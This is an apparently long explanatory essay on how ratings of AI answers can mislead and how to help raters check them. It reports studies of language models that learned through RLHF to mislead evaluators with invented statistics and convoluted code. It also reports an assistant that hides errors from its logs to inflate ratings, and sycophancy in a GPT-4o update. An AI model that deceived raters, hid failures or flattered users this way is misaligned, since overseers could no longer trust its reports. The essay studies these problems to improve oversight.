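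Detail remains a useful sign of expertise for longer than tone does, provided that the reader can check it. An author who gives a false date, dose or quotation risks being caught, but only if somebody looks it up. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, Gemini confirmed that a fictitious "AI & Democracy Summit" had taken place in Brussels in April 2025 and described its outcomes, with credible references on related topics.

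Extra detail also creates more chances to be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has about an 82% chance of being entirely correct, and one with thirty claims has about a 55% chance. A reader who takes length as a sign that everything in an answer is right will therefore put more trust in the answer that is more likely to contain an error. The longer answer may still be more useful, because it contains more true statements.

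Developers can make confident wording informative again by tying it to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted explanations to sound confident when the model's internal confidence was high and hesitant when it was low. This narrowed the gap between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. People also became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, closer to the model's own ability, without learning anything about the subject. The adjustment works only as well as the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and a reader can't tell from a single confident answer whether the developer has made this adjustment.

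## What happens when ratings become the target

Ratings based on signs of expertise may predict accuracy well when producers ignore the ratings, but badly when they try to raise them. Training a model on ratings is an extreme case because it changes the model in whatever way raises the predicted rating.

### Ten units of effort

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying for the measured duties draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

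Suppose a writer has ten units of effort to divide between polish and accuracy. A unit of polish adds 1 to the rating. A unit of accuracy adds 1 to hidden quality but only 0.2 to the rating, because raters notice few errors. If the writer splits the effort evenly, the rating is 5 + 1 = 6 and the hidden quality is 5. Putting all ten units into polish raises the rating to 10 but lowers the hidden quality to zero.

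Suppose there are many writers who don't care about the rating. They all split their effort evenly between polish and accuracy, but some have more effort to spend than others. A writer with *e* units of effort gets a rating of 0.6*e* and an accuracy of 0.5*e*, so ratings predict accuracy perfectly, and anyone who tests the ratings at this stage will find them excellent. Once the writers start working for the rating, they put all their effort into polish, so ratings rise to *e* while accuracy falls to zero.

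The result is this extreme because every unit of polish adds the same amount to the rating. With diminishing returns, the writer would keep some accuracy, but possibly very little. If the rating were √(polish) + 0.2√(accuracy), the writer would maximize it by putting about 0.4 of the ten units into accuracy.

### Selecting outputs and training on them

Choosing the best-rated of many finished outputs is safer, because the choice can't change how anyone made them. If ratings and hidden quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*, the best-rated of *n* outputs is on average *r* × *m* standard deviations better than a random one, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Selection therefore helps on average whenever *r* is positive. Since *m* is about 1.54 for ten outputs and 2.51 for a hundred, a correlation of 0.3 gives gains of about 0.46 and 0.75 standard deviations,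 respectively.

The correlation also has to hold among the highest-rated outputs, and the normal model assumes that it does. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a fabrication that raters like better than anything else. The chance that a batch includes such an answer is about 1% for a batch of ten and about 63% for a batch of a thousand. Whenever a batch includes one, choosing the highest-rated answer means choosing a fabrication.

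Training goes further than selection, because it makes highly rated kinds of answer more common and then draws new answers from the changed model. A rare fabrication can become a habit. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

reward − β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely loses about 4.6β. The penalty slows all changes, though, including corrections.

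### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on imperfect ratings affects people's ability to judge the results. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

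For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, written before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 evaluators of answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per judgment and could see the passage. The ten evaluators of programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

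| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

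The models' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only items that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. Evaluators who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so they weren't making less effort.

The trained model's errors had become harder to spot. In one example, it used invented statistics to argue for a wrong answer about open-access journals, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

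As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer key. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, these models gave unconvincing arguments even for right answers, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The control suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than training in general.

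### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the question-answering experiment gave the model little chance of answering correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models each chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

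They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had stayed at about 50%. When they put the two flaws back but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This result doesn't fit their claim that the two flaws entirely explain the original pattern, so the older model or its instructions probably mattered too.

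Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The original study's code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the post, the original team says that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

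The critics seem right that the reading experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But a reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who can't check anything. In the effort example's terms, accuracy added almost nothing to the rating, and the trained model became more persuasive. When the reward model could compare the answer with the passage, the trained model became more accurate.

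### Raters who see only part of what happened

AI systems increasingly act as well as write, and raters may see only a summary of what they did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. In their model, a rater sees some record of events, forms a belief about what really happened, and rates the outcome by its expected value under that belief. Training then finds the system whose records look best. Compared with the truly best system, the top-rated one can go wrong in two ways:

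- *deceptive inflation*: it earns higher ratings, and raters overestimate it more on average;
- *overjustification*: it produces worse results, but raters underestimate it less on average.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the top-rated system isn't truly the best, and the truly best one isn't top-rated, the top-rated one must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. A system's average rating minus its average true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the top-rated system, which has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best one. On average, raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

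Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. To use invented numbers, suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −4 because the user will waste time looking for the fault. Suppose also that half of all attempts fail. An assistant that shows its errors then averages 2 in both value and rating.

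An assistant that hides its errors has an average value of only 1, but its average rating is 2.8. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid an error, so she rates the blank log at −0.4. Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If she put the chance of a hidden error above 50%, training would no longer favor hiding errors.

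As an example of overjustification, suppose another installation always works but leaves no trace in the log. Its true value is 6, but the rater thinks there is only a 50% chance it happened and rates it 3. The assistant could print a long log that proves it did the work but takes 1 unit of the reader's time. The rating would rise from 3 to 5, while the true value would fall from 6 to 5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

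Developers could correct for some of this if they knew exactly what raters believed. However, if two outcomes always look the same to raters, ratings can reveal only their average value. In four small simulations, accounting for the rater's limited view produced the best behavior in three, though in one of those it did so by luck. Real raters also make mistakes that these idealized raters don't, so Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

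### Biases in reward models

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences of the people whose ratings it learned from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to change nothing else. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's.

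The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used technical jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used lists, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that has learned a slight preference for jargon will score the answer with jargon higher every time it detects no other difference between the two. This may be how weak preferences in the data become strong ones in the model, although the study doesn't isolate the mechanism.

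Adding training examples in which the exaggerated version loses reduced how often the reward model disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Even a complete fix would only make the reward model agree with its raters, who may be wrong.

### Warmth and accuracy

Some visible qualities may reduce accuracy directly, rather than by taking effort away from it as polish does in the effort example. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote AI replies from real conversations in a warmer style, without changing the content, and trained five models to imitate them. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and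 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations wasn't enough to cause the problem. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the change.

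The models in the study were trained by imitation, not on ratings, so the study doesn't show that ratings make models warmer. But if raters reward warmth, training on their ratings could plausibly make a model less accurate in the same way, especially for users who are upset or mistaken.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

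The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, which the new reward had also targeted.

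OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users discover a mistake later, but it would do little for credence qualities, which users can't verify even after the fact.

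### What training on ratings improves

RLHF became popular because it works well for much of what raters can see. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Less obvious qualities can also improve when raters can check them. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, raters could compare the two, and the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

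Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got more mixed results with four small models and a public collection of general preferences. The models failed to recognize 56.8% of morally wrong actions as wrong before training, and about 40% afterwards. But their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by about a quarter, and they agreed with stereotypes about two and a half times as often. Most of the damage came from the first stage, in which the models imitated the answers people had chosen, so optimization against a reward caused only a small part of it.

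Users also notice real errors and complain about them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined 1,000 cases in which users had criticized, corrected or questioned an AI answer in conversation. Two other models revised the answers, with and without seeing this feedback. Seeing it raised the share of revisions that addressed the user's point from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. AI judges often missed the benefit. When only the revision made with feedback addressed the user's point, they preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

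These figures don't measure how often the users were right. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the feedback, so giving in to a mistaken user could also count. Human checks agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on these conversations. The researchers also planted known errors in other answers, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was correct by design. Even feedback indicating only that something was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, raised the rate to 89.7%.

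Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions, not training, but they expect the benefit to carry over. Their results suggest that developers shouldn't discard user feedback just because AI judges detect no improvement. A specific correction is also easier to verify than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For example, a developer can look up whether two drugs interact before training on a correction about them.

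### When optimization is harmless

Whether optimizing for a rating does harm depends on the easiest way to raise the rating further. If making answers more accurate raises their ratings more than making them more flattering does, training will tend to make them more accurate. The correlation between ratings and accuracy in existing outputs doesn't show whether optimization will do harm, since the correlation was perfect in the effort example before the writers began to work for the rating.

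Optimization is also harmless for qualities on which the rater is the authority, such as whether a poem is pleasing. It can become less harmful for other qualities when polish stops raising the rating beyond some point. If that point were six units in the effort example, the writer would spend the other four on accuracy and get a rating of 6.8. Spelling and layout probably do reach such a point, but it is less clear that flattery or invented evidence does. The more reliable remedy is to raise the 0.2 that each unit of accuracy adds to the rating, for instance by helping raters check the content or, for code, by using tests as rewards.

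Developers can look for harm by measuring accuracy at several stages of training, using a measure they don't use as a reward. If ratings rise while accuracy stays flat or falls, they can stop training or change the reward. For the lithium chatbot, a pharmacist could check a hundred answers from each stage. This would probably reveal a fall from 70% correct to 50%, but could easily miss a fall to 65%.

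## Giving raters help with checking

If raters reward polish because they notice few errors, developers can try to help them notice more. They can hire experts, supply a correct answer for comparison, split an answer into separate claims, or have another AI system point out possible flaws. Each method is meant to help raters see some aspect of quality they would otherwise miss. Researchers can test whether it does by giving raters outputs already known to be right or wrong. The most useful measure is often the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.

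### Expert raters

One remedy is to hire experts. A pharmacist would probably reject the ibuprofen answer at once, but how well this remedy works depends on the field. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They came from rival schools of research, Kahneman's known for documenting biases and Klein's for studying skilled practitioners, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough to learn from, and the professional must have had the opportunity to learn its patterns.

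A task can be predictable even when each outcome is uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but still wins more often than a bad one. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people need immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable. People in some respected professions don't get such feedback. *Expertise*, an online chapter on corporate decisions, mentions recruiters and admissions officers, who typically don't see how their choices turn out, and judges, who don't quickly learn the results of their parole decisions.

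These conditions concern intuition, so they matter most when an expert rates quickly. A pharmacist needs only time and access to look up a drug interaction in a database, but with forty seconds per answer she has to rely on what she has learned from practice. She may have years of practice with drug interactions but none with the mistakes AI systems make in fluent prose. If nobody tells her which of her ratings were wrong, she won't get much better at spotting those mistakes.

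Experts disagree fairly often even when they have plenty of time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, experts compared unlabeled AI and human versions of the same piece of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

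The measure gives partial credit for ties. If a grader's score *H* is 1 for preferring the AI version, 0 for preferring the human one and 0.5 for a tie, the agreement between two graders is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two graders who picked among the three options at random would score about 56%, so 71% is only about 15 points above chance. If nobody declared a tie, every comparison had one right answer, and graders erred independently, each grader would have to be right about 82% of the time to produce 71% agreement. If they shared errors, they could be right less often and still agree that much. Some of the disagreement is probably about taste, since the graders also considered things like structure, style and format.

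### Reference answers

A rater who has a correct answer only has to compare it with the answer she is rating. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps AI judges. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 AI answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers then tested how well five AI models could reproduce those verdicts.

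The table shows how well one of the judges, GPT-4o, agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a human expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

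All five judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer, and giving them a correct reference answer removed most or all of the difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could presumably answer more of these questions, but there will be harder ones it can't answer.

A reference with a mistake in it can be worse than no reference. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with a correct human reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a reference into which people had edited a mistake. Mistakes also occur in references that nobody has altered. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the existing benchmark and found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15. Experts don't have to write every reference, however. References that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed to be correct gave a kappa of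 0.61, not far below the human-written ones.

References probably help people for the same reason: comparing two answers takes less knowledge than working one out. With a note saying that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, the man with the sore back could reject the reassuring answer without knowing any pharmacology. Krumdick and colleagues didn't measure this benefit, though, because all their human experts had the reference. Even with it, the three experts who marked each answer reached the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, and the researchers excluded another 14% as too ambiguous to use. The experts were told to fail an answer for any error, so they may have had to follow a whole calculation as well as compare the results.

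The bigger limitation is that somebody has to know the answer already. Developers can prepare reference answers for a fixed set of test questions, but not for questions users have yet to ask. If they had a verified answer to a user's question, they could show it to the user.

### Separate claims and checked quotations

A rater without a reference can still check an answer one claim at a time. Suppose the first chatbot answer claims that ibuprofen relieves back pain, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that it is safe with lithium. A rater who scores the whole answer may miss that the lithium claim is false because the rest sounds right, just as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked irrelevant texts as less factual. If the rater has to score the lithium claim separately, they know to look up whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium.

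The separate ratings still have to be combined into a single verdict. Averaging them would give this answer two out of three, which is too high for advice that could poison somebody. A stricter rule is to reject an answer if any claim fails, but then the rater's mistakes accumulate. Suppose she catches 60% of false claims and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones, independently of each other. She will accept about 30% of ten-claim answers that contain one false claim, but only about 74% of entirely correct ones.

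Splitting also doesn't help with omissions. If the chatbot never mentions lithium, its answer is dangerous even if every claim in it is true. A checklist of what a good answer must contain would catch this, but somebody who knows the subject has to write it.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant that combines a checklist with quotations from the case file. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, here usually a person sued over a debt. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the documents support the claimed date of the last payment. The assistant extracts relevant passages, discards any that its software can't find in the case file, and uses the rest to recommend whether the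 case satisfies each requirement. The reviewer sees the passages and can open the page each came from.

In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and took about a quarter less time. Accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved a good deal just by agreeing with it. But students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests they caught some of its mistakes.

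Both groups used the same checklist, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting the task helped. It tested recommendations with quotations that students could verify. The software guarantees that a quotation is genuine, but the student still has to decide whether it settles the point.

### Evidence and verdicts

An AI assistant can show a rater the evidence it found, its own conclusion, or both. In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. The crowdworkers relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Showing them one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this problem, but did not work significantly better than showing them the retrieved passages.

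Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the question in more detail at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers had trained an AI fact-checker to search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict and a confidence level. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of raters and concentrated on 280 sentences for which its confidence was low. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

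Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did best overall. When the fact-checker's verdict, hidden from them, was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were correct about 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled out, so the fuller help didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

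These figures show how often raters followed the fact-checker's wrong verdicts, not how often they accepted false sentences, because the fact-checker could also wrongly reject a true one. The explanation made the fact-checker's mistakes more convincing, much as the invented statistics did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

Jain and colleagues also looked at dividing the work between the AI fact-checker and human raters. If the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority of raters with quotations decided the others, 91.3% of all 1,918 judgments were correct. The figure was 89.3% if the raters were unaided, and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. This approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, as it was here.

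### Critiques and debates

Critiques try to make use of the fact that a rater who can't find an error may still be able to confirm one. After one model writes an answer, a second model, or another copy of the same one, lists possible flaws and where each occurs. The rater checks these flaws and then rates the answer. In the lithium case, the second model might write that the answer ignores a known interaction, and the rater could look for that interaction in the leaflet that comes with the drug.

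The critic can miss a flaw or invent one, and a critic that reports more flaws tends to invent more. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier work, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the critic an opponent. Two equally capable models defend opposite assigned answers over several rounds, each trying to expose weaknesses in the other's case. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, and developers can then train the models to win. Proponents hope that a case for a false answer contains a false step and that the honest debater can direct the judge to it, so that the judge needs to check only that step instead of the whole subject.

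For instance, if the debater defending ibuprofen claims that only very high doses affect lithium, its opponent can quote a leaflet that contradicts this, and the judge can read it. But if the dispute depends on how the kidneys handle sodium, the judge may still be unable to tell who is right and choose the debater who sounds more confident.

Debate has had mixed results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier experiments. Short debates about long reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. Debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a source text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debates didn't consistently work better than having judges answer directly.

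Carro and colleagues tested non-experts on topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for roughly half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

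The improvement after debates was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than the abstract suggests. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the debates had only confused people into guessing.

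Combining judges' answers gave better results. Carro and colleagues used individual answers to calculate how groups would have voted, with more weight for confident members. The accuracy of these calculated votes rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In the sessions where judges discussed a debate with each other, the discussion added nothing to what they had gained from the debate. Confident answers were more often correct. Across the participants who had read debates, including those in the discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74% of answers with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

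The same debates didn't reliably help AI judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. So a developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model to save money can't assume that debates will make the model more accurate.

### Deferring to the model

A person can become more accurate with an AI system's help without checking anything it says. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model contributed to the improvement.

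*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for the gains on general-knowledge questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was harmful, but it is not what one would expect if cross-examination had produced the gains. In a separate task about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full, conversation length made no difference.

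Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and would have to guess the rest. Alone, she would get about 40 right. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, she can answer her 20, copy the model on the other 80 and get 80 right. That is better than she or the model would do alone, but she has accepted all 20 of the model's errors on the questions she couldn't answer. If researchers reported only her total, she would look like a good overseer.

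In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from an old model, GPT-3.5. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its arguments for both options were right 73%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

In their main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, which is close to a critique. People with the list got 73% right and people without it 74%, so again neither group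 did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many treated the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." GPT-4's research questions were part of the problem, since experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson toward the correct answer.

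Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help and that longer debates may do better. Still, comparing raters who get help with people who always accept the model's answer is a sensible minimum test. If the raters do no better, the help has not yet made them a useful check on the model.

### Making wrong answers easier to reject

Help that works has to make wrong answers easier to reject, and not only right answers easier to accept. Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong:

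| Help | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments out of 100 | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 12 | 67 | 80% |
| A persuasive explanation | 63 | 18 | 75 | 78% |
| Evidence the rater can check | 54 | 9 | 75 | 86% |

The persuasive explanation and the checkable evidence both raise raters' accuracy from 67% to 75%. But with the persuasive explanation, raters also accept 60% of wrong answers, up from 40%, so their approval is slightly less trustworthy than it was without help. The explanation also doesn't strengthen the incentive to be correct, because raters approve of correct answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones with or without it. Checkable evidence increases that gap to 47 points.

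Some of the real results look like the last row. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, correct references made the AI judges less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In the court experiment, students with the assistant rejected 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while unaided students rejected 11. For defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, the result improved only from 8 of 11 to 9 of 11. Jain and colleagues' quotations passed a weaker version of the test, since they helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

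Developers can measure false acceptance by mixing answers they know to be wrong into the raters' work, but they would have to repeat the test periodically. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, its quotations no longer helped, and showing raters its reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

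## Ratings of AI medical answers

Before helping raters check a medical answer, a developer has to know which parts of it they can't judge alone. For the two answers about ibuprofen and lithium, the parts divide roughly like this:

| Part of the answer | Example | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | Is the advice easy to follow, and does it frighten him? | The patient |
| Correctness | Does ibuprofen raise lithium levels? | A clinician |
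| Omissions | Should the answer have asked about his kidneys? | A clinician, ideally one with his records |
| Effect on health | Does his lithium level stay in the safe range? | Nobody, until somebody tests his blood |

A man taking lithium can say whether an answer seemed clear, but to find out whether he understood it, someone has to ask what he would now do. A blood test would be weak evidence of the answer's effect, because his lithium level might have risen anyway.

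### Lay ratings of inaccurate answers

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues published the best-known early comparison of a chatbot with doctors. The study, now mainly of historical interest, used questions that patients had posted on a public forum. Health professionals rated ChatGPT's replies as better and more empathetic than the doctors'. The professionals were suitable raters for accuracy, but patients are better judges of empathy. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer, so the preferred reply was usually the longer one.

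In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how laypeople rate medical answers. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classified 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten replies without knowing the source.

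| Reply | Called valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If the same rates applied to all 150 of GPT-3's answers, a layperson's approval would raise the chance that an answer was highly accurate only from 56% to about 58%. Disapproval would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 33%, but participants would disapprove of fewer than one answer in eleven. The gap between 95% and 87% is also uncertain, because the experiment used only 30 replies of each kind and a few unusual replies could have shifted the averages.

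Clarity might explain these ratings. Participants found GPT-3's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors', and some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors and half-finished sentences. A doctor writing more carefully would probably have received higher ratings. Length doesn't explain the ratings, since all three kinds of reply averaged between 40 and 47 words.

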